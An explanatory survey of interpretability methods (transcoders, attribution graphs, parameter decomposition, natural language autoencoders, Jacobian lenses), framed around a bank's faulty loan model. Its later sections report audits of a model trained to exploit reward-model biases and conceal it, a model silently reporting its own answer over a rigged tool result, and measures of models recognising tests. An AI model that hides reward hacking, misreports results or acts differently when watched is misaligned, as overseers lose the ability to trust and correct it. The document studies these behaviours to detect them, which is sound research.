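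### Transcoders

MLP layers make circuits hard to trace because the strength of a link through them depends on the input. Suppose one neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z + r - 1)$, where $z$ is the strength of "old form" and $r$ is the total from everything else. If $z = 0.5$ and $r = 0$, the neuron outputs zero, and a small increase in $z$ changes nothing. On another form where $r = 1$, the same increase passes through in full. A latent found after the MLP usually combines many such neurons, so its links to earlier latents have no fixed strength.

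Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describe a limitation of patching on a single input. It may show that a latent for Polish surnames drives a later latent, but it doesn't show whether English surnames would drive it too, or whether Polish surnames fail to drive it on some inputs.

Their remedy is the transcoder, a wide, sparse network that imitates one MLP. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds its own input, whereas a transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output:

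$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - (W_d f(x) + b_d) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

Each latent $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which it adds to the residual stream. Its direct contribution to a latent $j$ in a later layer, at the same position, is

$$f_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The strength $f_i(x)$ changes with the input, but the dot product stays the same. The nonlinear function still acts, but now inside each latent, on the sum of the contributions it receives, so it no longer complicates the links between latents.

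Because the links are fixed, researchers can learn something about a latent without looking at any text. Dunefsky and colleagues compared the encoder vector of one latent in GPT-2 Small with the vector for every token in the vocabulary. The best matches were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", and they concluded that the latent generally responds to Polish surnames. (It is probably a little broader than that, since "-oglu" is Turkish and "-chenko" Ukrainian.)

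Transcoders don't seem to be harder to interpret than sparse autoencoders. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder latents and 38 of 50 autoencoder latents. The largest model they used had 1.4 billion parameters.

A transcoder only imitates the network, and Sawant and Krejčí pass on a warning from Chris Olah that it may predict the right output without using the network's own mechanism. For example, one program can add the numbers from 1 to 100 in a loop while another uses a formula. They give the same answer, but studying the formula would reveal nothing about a bug in the loop.

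### Building an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues turned transcoders into a general method for explaining a model's output on one prompt. They applied it to a small 18-layer transformer and to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

They begin by training a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer, but it can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $l$ is therefore a sum over latents from every layer up to $l$:

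$$\hat y^{\,l} = \sum_{k \le l} W_d^{k \to l} f^k$$

This shortens the chains a person has to read. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one per layer, produced a path of seven Copenhagen latents in a row, which the cross-layer version reduced to latents in the first layer. But the ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other from layer to layer. If the model does this too, the shorter graph leaves out part of its mechanism.

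The replacement model uses the transcoder in place of all the MLPs and leaves attention unchanged. For the 18-layer transformer, the largest transcoder had 10 million latents, and its replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it excluded prompts on which the original was more than 80% confident. But a replacement that differs from the original half the time is not much use for finding out why the original made a particular mistake.

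They therefore correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add back the difference between the true MLP output and the reconstruction. Each difference becomes an error node in the graph. They also freeze the attention patterns (the weights each head gives to earlier positions) and the rescaling factors between layers. These corrections guarantee that the outputs exactly match the original model's, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

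With these parts frozen, a latent's input is simply the sum of its incoming links:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of source $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of all direct paths from $s$ to the target $t$, whether along the residual stream or through the frozen attention heads. The sources are latents, the prompt's tokens and error nodes.

Each graph explains only one prompt because its attention patterns are frozen. Another prompt produces different attention patterns, which change the weights of the links that pass through the attention heads. The same restriction applies to *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends circuit tracing to the image generator FLUX.1[schnell].

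A graph with frozen attention also doesn't explain why a head attends where it does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes each head by two matrices, one for where it attends and one for what it moves, and the graph covers only the second. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a sentence that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph for the next word shows "Sally" being copied from earlier in the text, but it doesn't show that a head attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it.

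The same thing happened when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which year the Second World War ended and gave it three options. The graph traced the answer "B" to a latent for text that follows a "B", but did not show how the model had picked 1945. The bank's fault could be similar. If the colon made an attention head read the wrong field, the graph would show the wrong number arriving at the last position but would not connect it with the colon.

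### Reading one node

Suppose the engineers build a graph for a wrongly declined form and look at the inputs to "financial risk".

| Source | Activity | Link weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "old form" | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| "steady income" | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| "local branch" | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Error node | | | 0.3 |
| **Total** | | | **1.4** |

The three latents contribute 1.1 and the error node adds 0.3, so about 21% of the total is unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues ignore signs when they score a graph, so that positive and negative links can't cancel. With their method, the unexplained share would be 0.3 out of 1.8, or 17%.

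Even a small error can determine whether a latent activates, because the latents are inactive below a threshold. If the threshold for "financial risk" were 1.2, the three named sources would not have activated it without the error node. The engineers couldn't trace the error node's contribution any further because nothing in the graph leads into an error node.

Error nodes may well cause the most trouble on the inputs that matter most for debugging, because faulty behaviour often involves strange inputs. Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a request for malware in which the letters of some words were scrambled. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't tell what had led to the refusal. The prompt was unlike ordinary text, and the transcoder probably reconstructed it badly.

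### Pruning, grouping and testing

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues rescale the links into each node so that their sizes add up to 1, and collect them in a matrix $A$. The entries of $A^2$ then give the strength of all two-step paths, those of $A^3$ all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of one node on another is

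$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

In the bank's graph, "old form" supplies 1.2 of the total input of 1.8 to "financial risk", or 67%. If "financial risk" supplies 30% of the input to the "decline" logit, the path from "old form" through "financial risk" to "decline" has a strength of $0.67 \times 0.3$, or about 20%. The graph omits nodes with little influence on the output.

The researchers measure what this loses with a completeness score, the share of input to the important nodes that doesn't come from errors or removed nodes. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes scored 0.87, one of 55 scored 0.70, and one of 27 scored 0.58, so a graph small enough to take in at a glance can leave out quite a lot.

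People still have to group related latents by hand. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no latent was active on all twelve. To describe the step that leads to "during", someone has to decide which of the narrower latents belong together. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering them automatically, but no method gave all the groups they needed. Grouping by hand gives the researcher a lot of freedom to arrange the latents into a neat explanation.

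The graph's explanation therefore needs testing on the original model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph has one pathway for the rough size of the sum and another for its last digit. The researchers reversed the activity of the latents for a number ending in 6, and the answer changed from 95 to 98. Only the last digit changed, as expected from the graph. The exact digit may not mean much. The 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9, but reversing the latents for a number ending in 9 changed the answer to 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

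Such tests are fairly coarse. The researchers usually changed several latents at once, kept attention frozen, and chose the range of layers where the change had the largest effect. In a more systematic check, they ablated individual latents and compared the effects on later latents with the influence scores from the graph, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in the corrected replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers. The evidence therefore supports a link between neighbouring layers better than a long chain.

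Researchers outside Anthropic can build these graphs for open models with the tools in Anthropic's *Open source circuit tracing*, released in May 2025. For example, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces circuits in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, using a separate transcoder with 163,840 latents for each layer, and checks the labels by intervening on the latents. But the method often gives no clear answer. Graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku gave satisfying insight on about 25% of prompts, according to *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, a summary of interpretability research.

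### Removing gender from a profession classifier

A circuit can guide a repair even when every training example contains the same misleading cue. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* with a method called SHIFT. They applied sparse autoencoders to the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, and treated the latents and reconstruction errors as the circuit's nodes.

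To estimate the effect of a node, they averaged the gradient at ten points between the node's original value $a$ and its replacement $a'$:

$$\Delta m \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{1}{10} \sum_{k=1}^{10} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a + \frac{k}{10}(a' - a)}$$

Here $m$ is the output to be explained. This method takes more compute than using the gradient at a single point, but it was considerably more accurate in the earliest layers, where the single gradient underestimated the effects.

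They trained a classifier on short biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted profession perfectly, so the labels did not determine which of the two the classifier would learn. They then tested it on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

The circuit behind the classifier's training accuracy contained 67 latents. The researchers looked at the text that activated each latent and the words it promoted, judged that 55 were unrelated to profession, and set those to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the original biased data with the 55 latents still set to zero. The table gives accuracy on the balanced set. A gender accuracy of 50% means the classifier's predictions carry no information about gender, and "worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

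| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Best 55 neurons, chosen with labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with retraining did nearly as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any balanced labels. This is one of the clearest demonstrations that unsupervised latents can help repair a model. The bank has a similar problem, because its old forms and its depressed town always appeared together. Its engineers could trace the latents behind the model's decisions and remove those that respond to the forms' layout.

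The experiment was easier than most real debugging, however. The researchers had built the bias into the data, so they knew gender would be in the circuit, and few people think gender should decide whether someone is a nurse. A latent for the applicant's town would be much harder to judge, since the local economy may really affect repayment.

The comparison with neurons is also weaker than it looks, because Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any single coordinate, including coordinates of the residual stream, which has no preferred axes. Their failure to interpret these coordinates is weak evidence about the MLP neurons on which Arora and colleagues later traced circuits.

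*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the task on three language models with a different method for finding circuits. Profession accuracy was about the same as with SHIFT and gender accuracy stayed near 50%, but the method needed fewer latents and much less computing time. This makes the result more convincing, though the dataset and the kind of bias are the same.

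Marks and colleagues also tried to find circuits without choosing a task. They grouped passages that produced similar activations or gradients in Pythia-70M, so that each cluster might correspond to one behaviour, and computed circuits for thousands of these clusters. Some clusters mixed mechanisms. In one, the model continued a numbered sequence partly with a general latent for "the next number" and partly with latents that detected an earlier example of the same pattern. The researchers say that evaluating circuits found this way is still an open problem.

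### Why a model invents an answer

In a companion study to *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic used attribution graphs to investigate invented answers. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku replied that it could find no record of him. The graph contained a group of latents for being unable to answer. Latents that are active whenever a user is talking to the assistant had positive links to this group, so being unable to answer seems to be the default. Latents for unfamiliar names strengthened the group's activity further.

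For Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". Latents for known people and known answers were active and, through negative links, suppressed the latents for being unable to answer. When the researchers forced these "known" latents on in the Batkin prompt, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess.

This suggests that the mechanism can misfire when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact that the user wants. When asked for a paper by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the "known" latents were weakly active. When the researchers suppressed these latents strongly enough, the latents for unfamiliar names and for being unable to answer became more active, and the model declined to name a paper. It had declined without any intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

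The researchers could not have found this mechanism from the Karpathy graph alone, because a graph shows only active latents and the problem was that the latents for being unable to answer were not active enough. They found it by comparing prompts about known and unknown people. If the old layout suppressed a latent in the bank's model that should block a decline when income is high, the engineers would have to make the same kind of comparison.

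The evidence for the mechanism is good but incomplete. Activating the latents for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the latents' natural activity. There is independent support from another model. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* notes that researchers found corresponding latents there and confirmed their effect by intervening, although they tested only English.

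The intervention isn't a ready-made fix either, because suppressing the "known" latents on the Jordan question sometimes made the model express uncertainty about an answer it had previously got right. A developer who suppressed them on every prompt would probably get fewer invented answers but more needless refusals. A better fix would need to act only when the name is familiar and the fact is missing, and the study did not find a latent for that.

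### Decomposing the weights

Transcoders replace part of the network with something else. Parameter decomposition avoids this by splitting the network's own weights into parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the idea with attribution-based parameter decomposition, which treats all the weights as one long vector $\theta$ and looks for components that add up to it:

$$\theta = \sum_c \theta_c$$

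The components should be simple, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input. The method uses gradients to estimate which components matter for an input, adds up the top $k$, and runs the network again with only those weights. Training then adjusts the components so that this second output matches the original. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network.

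*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) has the same aims but tests the components by randomly weakening them. It also splits each weight matrix into much cheaper pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each piece responds to one direction, $v_c$, and writes to another, $u_c$. A separate network predicts each piece's causal importance $g_c$ on the current input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). The method then multiplies each piece by a random number between $g_c$ and 1. Training keeps the output close to the original while making the importances as small as possible.

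Random weakening can miss pieces that cancel each other. Suppose one piece raises the logit for "decline" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, and weakening both by similar amounts changes it little, but removing only one changes it by 5. With thousands of pieces, random weakening rarely tests the combinations that matter. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds an optimiser that searches for the most damaging combination of supposedly removable pieces. It also adds a penalty on pieces that many inputs need, because a single piece can otherwise do two unrelated jobs.

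| Method | What training minimises | Largest network |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution-based | Output error with only the top $k$ components, and the components' complexity | Toy models |
| Stochastic | Output error under random weakening, and the importances | Toy models; later, one layer of GPT-2 Small |
| Adversarial | The same, plus output error under the worst weakening found and a penalty on frequently needed pieces | A four-layer language model with 67 million parameters |

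In the 67-million-parameter model, about 10,000 pieces contributed to the output, and an average of 205 were needed for each token. With only the needed pieces switched on, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, about the level the original model had reached after 12% of its training. The decomposition also covers attention, including which tokens the heads attend to, and many pieces span several heads.

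Bushnaq and colleagues used the pieces to show that a small circuit can be misleading. After "The princess lost", their model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They found six pieces that were enough to produce this answer, and using only those six raised the probability to 0.895. But when the optimiser could weaken the other pieces by any amount, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that guarded against such combinations kept 150 pieces. The six pieces favour "her", but they don't suppress other pathways that would predict different words. Switching off everything else also switched off those pathways, which may be why the probability of "her" went up.

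The worst-case test is very strict, since it includes combinations that may never arise in normal use. Failing it shows that a circuit can reproduce an output and still omit most of what determines it, though the six pieces could still be the right ones. The omissions matter to an engineer who plans to edit the network and needs to know what else will change.

The larger decomposition also has limits. Twenty steps of the adversarial search disturbed its outputs only moderately, but 160 steps made them almost unrelated to the original model's. In a discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a commenter notes that the method would have trouble separating circuits that are all in use on every token. The team's announcement, narrated on LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), still calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". That may prove right, but a model with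 67 million parameters is tiny by current standards.

They also tried editing the model by hand. One piece was active almost only on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They changed this piece's output so that the model would complete emoticons with "o", making a surprised face, without affecting how it handled other colons. For comparison, they trained a small add-on to the same weight matrix to do the same job. With 10 training examples, the add-on disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less.

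Bushnaq and colleagues chose this task because the relevant pieces were unusually easy to find, so it is a favourable case for editing by hand. They think hand editing is most promising where good training examples are hard to get. The bank can easily retype its applications in both layouts, so it would probably do better to retrain.

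## Descriptions in words: autoencoders that pass through text

The methods so far find parts that a person or a language model must then put into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method that produces English directly. They trained one language model to describe an activation in a few short paragraphs and a second to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They call the pair a natural language autoencoder (NLA). With an NLA trained on their own model, the bank's engineers could read a description of an activation from a wrongly declined form.

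### The round trip

Both halves of the autoencoder start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer (AV) receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation inserted in place of one special token's vector. The activation reconstructor (AR) keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It processes the description, and a learned linear map plus a constant turns its vector at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

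If $h$ is an activation, scaled to length 1, and $z$ is a description sampled from the verbalizer, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\,\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and the true activations as targets. The verbalizer is harder to train because its output consists of separate words, and no gradient can pass back through them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning, with the negative error as the reward:

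$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2$$

For the open models, they sample a group of descriptions of the same activation and compare each reward with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four descriptions of one activation give errors of 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7. Their values of $A$ are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so training makes the first description more likely and the last less likely. Training also penalizes the verbalizer for drifting far from the way it wrote at the start.

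Training and running these autoencoders takes a lot of compute. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. The finished verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every position is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### A warm start on another model's summaries

Without fine-tuning, a copy of the model produces nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore cut snippets of text at random points, had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each one, and fine-tuned both halves on pairs of activations and summaries. This typically brought the variance explained to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8.

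The method is unsupervised in the sense that matters for debugging. Nobody labels activations as "Russian" or "old form", so the search isn't limited to concepts that somebody thought of in advance. But roughly half of the final score comes from imitating another model's writing, which is a form of supervision. Some early runs without the warm start degenerated into garbled text even while reconstruction improved, so the reconstruction objective doesn't produce readable English by itself.

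The summaries also shape the descriptions. Opus was prompted to give the four or five features a language model would use to predict the next token, and to focus on what the model must be "thinking about". So before it received any reward for reconstruction, the verbalizer had already learned to write as if reporting a model's thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

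To check whether the two halves of the autoencoder had developed a private code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change reduced the variance explained only slightly, so most of the usable information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Activation oracles and fixed dictionaries

An activation oracle is also a language model that takes in an activation, but it answers questions about the activation, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train it on questions whose answers they already know from the context. In one dataset, an earlier instruction determines what the assistant will talk about, and the oracle must predict that topic from an activation.

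An oracle suits an engineer who already has a definite question. The bank's engineers could ask one whether the applicant is young but, as with probes, they might never think to ask about colons. An oracle's answer can also be a guess based on the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings changed the scores by about 10% in either direction. On a question about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

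The two methods can be combined by training an oracle from a trained verbalizer, which is a better starting point than the original model. But training a model to reproduce the text that came before an activation often works about as well and takes less compute.

A sparse autoencoder cannot express a concept that its dictionary doesn't cover. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) point out this limitation for every method with a fixed inventory in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. But with a sparse autoencoder, an engineer can see exactly which latent was active and how strongly. A verbalizer is an entire language model, so nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given phrase, and it may infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

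The verbalizer does respond to the activation, though. Blasi Núñez and colleagues added and subtracted the activations for different words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and gave the results to the published verbalizers for four open models. When they took the activations at the words themselves, 80–87% of the descriptions contained the word that completes the analogy, and almost none contained the subtracted word. No text had produced these combined vectors, so the verbalizers could not have been reproducing a familiar passage.

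### Replies in the wrong language

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript that ended in a Russian reply, the descriptions referred to Russian before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it. The word "vodka" appeared later, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne".

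They then examined five transcripts in which the model switched into Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often the descriptions named each language. The descriptions named the language of the eventual reply well before the model began writing in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero throughout. A verbalizer that mentioned foreign languages at random would have named the wrong ones too.

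The descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user was "really" a speaker of another language. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated foreign-language prompts into English for the training data and left the replies untranslated. A model trained on such pairs would learn to detect faint signs of the user's original language. The researchers searched the training data and found pairs of this kind.

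This is the study's best debugging result because the faulty pairs exist whether or not the descriptions were accurate. It is hard to think of a question that would have led an oracle to the same idea. Retraining without those pairs would directly test whether they caused the switching.

### A tool result the model ignored

In another case, the user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

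The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then used that answer. To check, the researchers built an attribution graph, which doesn't depend on the written descriptions. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model processed the original problem, and these features influenced the final answer more than the tool's 492 did.

The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. The attribution graph confirms where 491 came from but doesn't test this conclusion. A developer deciding what to fix would need to know whether it is correct.

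### Editing the words

An NLA can also turn an edited description into an intervention. If $z$ is the original description and $z'$ the edited one, the researchers compute $\Delta = AR(z') - AR(z)$ and steer the model with it:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. Replacing the rabbit, carrots and "habit" in the description with a mouse, cheese and "house" changed the rhyme to match the edit about half the time. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

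In a second experiment, the system prompt revealed that even numbers earned a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions produced a direction that made odd answers much more common, while a random direction had a smaller effect. This is more convincing than the mouse example because the edit contained no instruction to give an odd number. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

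The bank's engineers could use the same method to change "old form" to "new form" in a description and see whether the logit for "decline" falls. As with any steering experiment, a fall would show that the direction affects the decision, but not that the rest of the description is correct.

### An audit without the faulty training data

In the cases above, the researchers started from a strange output. They also tested whether an NLA helps an auditor find a hidden motive, using a deliberately faulty version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from an earlier auditing exercise. The model's training text included invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, such as by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so.

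To succeed, the auditor, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to establish in its report that the model had learned about these biases as a known phenomenon, not just list odd habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with no access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and under 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools.

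| Training data the agent could search | Adding an NLA | Adding a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Success rose from under 3% to 12–15% | No reliable improvement |
| All stages | Success rose | No reliable improvement |
| Only the pretraining text, including the invented documents | No benefit, because search alone worked well | No reliable improvement |

The sparse autoencoder had latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The NLA helped the agents make this connection but did not significantly increase the number of habits they found. In a typical success, an agent got a recipe with chocolate in it, ran the NLA over the reply, and found descriptions of the chocolate as a known reward-model bias.

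A success rate of 12–15% is useful mainly to someone who can recognise the right answer. If ten audits each had an independent 13.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 77% of the time, but the developer would also receive eight or nine wrong reports.

The phrase "without training data" also needs qualifying. The NLA's own training text did not contain the invented documents, but both halves began as copies of the faulty model, which had been trained on them. The verbalizer might therefore have produced the Oxford study from its own weights, given a fairly vague cue. The description would still help an auditor, but it would be weaker evidence about what the activation contained.

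Blasi Núñez and colleagues provide a partial check by using verbalizers trained on the original models to study fine-tuned ones. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of models trained to conceal a secret word, and the resulting descriptions revealed the word for most of these models. However, the secret words were ordinary words, whereas the original Haiku would have had no information about a fictional study.

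The choice of layer also helped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues placed the NLA just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a relevant feature. Descriptions from NLAs placed two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text that produced the activation. One description of a passage on Korean history named a historical source that the passage did not mention, and others quoted sentences that were not in the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of such errors stayed roughly flat throughout training.

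*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives a typical example. The source text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The description correctly identified an event promoting Korean at a university, but placed it at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago.

Descriptions are more reliable about the general theme than about names and quotations, and a claim that recurs at several nearby positions is more likely to be true than one that appears once. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for repeated themes and seek independent confirmation before relying on a finding. This approach suited the language switches, where the fault was itself the general theme. It would suit the bank's case less well, because the fault there depends on a punctuation mark, and a reader following this approach would discount such a small detail.

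The researchers tested the rules only on claims about the input text, which anyone can check against the original. Repetition is also imperfect evidence, because the verbalizer may make the same mistake about similar activations.

Bazzani and Mossing substantially reduced the errors in an NLA for Qwen3-8B by adding 50 training steps in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. However, the NLA became worse at detecting concepts that they had injected into the activations. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, which is an easy way to avoid making false claims.

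### Whether good reconstruction shows that a description is true

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can identify the right activation while being wrong about what the activation does. In their hypothetical example, a description says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to rebuild the activation, the second could be false with little effect on the reconstruction score.

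*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested something close to this on a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, scoring each description by how close its reconstruction was to the real activation. The original description scored better than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It scored better than copies with one claim changed to something absent from the conversation only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50% and the standard error is 6.7 points.

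The reconstructions were already about 22 degrees away from the true activation, and changing one claim added only 0.06 degrees. For vectors of length 1, that raises the squared error by about half a per cent, so the training objective barely penalizes a single false claim.

The test covered only 35 conversations, and it treated the verbalizer's original descriptions as true. Some of them probably contained false claims, and there is no reason to expect a worse reconstruction when one false claim replaces another. So the true figure may be somewhat better than 60%.

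Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similarly weak signal by deleting claims. Removing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, and removing a false but related claim damaged it more than removing an unrelated one, though both trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that these differences may only reflect how close a claim is to the text's subject, since true claims tend to be the closest. The rate of false claims stayed flat during training, which supports their explanation.

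A reconstructor can score well without a description. Bazzani and Mossing trained one on only the last 12 tokens of the source text, and it explained 0.64 of the variance. On some tasks, such as describing how Qwen3-8B solved a maths problem, the NLA's descriptions became less useful after the first 100 training steps while reconstruction kept improving.

The descriptions can still contain information that is hard to get from the model in other ways. Qwen3-8B guessed a writer's age group, native language or historical period better from the descriptions than from the writing itself, under almost every wording of the question. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the writing alone, so an investigator with a stronger model may not need the descriptions for this.

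Claims about a model's inner state are the hardest to check. Anthropic reports that NLA descriptions indicated awareness of being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations. The measure rose when the researchers steered the model towards such awareness, fell when they steered it away, and tended to fall when they made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that the measure would behave the same way if the model represented only that a prompt looked artificial. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing tests, but they can't establish that the model believed it was being tested.

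The most important claims for debugging are about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the bank's model would have approved the same form with bars. Bazzani and Mossing tried to use descriptions to determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of their changes to the method helped. They also cite a study in which using NLAs as well as the transcript did not improve predictions of whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour. To find out whether the bars matter, the bank would do better to retype the form with them and run the model again.

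### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to interpret neurons, also converts activations into words without labels. It uses the average effect of small changes in activations on the final layer to rank the tokens that an activation tends to make the model output, immediately or later. Gurnee and colleagues found "reward" and "bias" among the listed tokens in a model trained to get high scores from biased reward models.

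Such a list can't contain an invented quotation, and it takes far less compute to produce than an NLA description. But each entry is a single token, and the list doesn't show how the concepts are related. If "colon" and "risk" both appeared for a loan form, the engineers still wouldn't know whether one had led to the other. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens also favours certain directions, roughly those along which a small change grows strongly and consistently through the network. A concept missing from the list may therefore still be present in the activation.

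In about the first third of a model's layers, the J-lens's readings are mostly noise. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* reduces the noise by changing how gradients pass backwards through the network, for example by treating rescaling factors as constants. On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the revised lens shows "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens first shows it at layer 14.

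In October 2026, Anthropic described the J++ lens, a further refinement that uses the same backward pass. The original lens averages over all positions equally, including some with very noisy gradients. The new version groups the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a matrix for each cluster, and combines the matrices using learned weights, which mostly serve to discard the bad clusters. It also filters out spurious tokens. In Anthropic's preliminary tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. The result is still one matrix per layer, so researchers can substitute it directly for the original.

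## From a failing output to its cause

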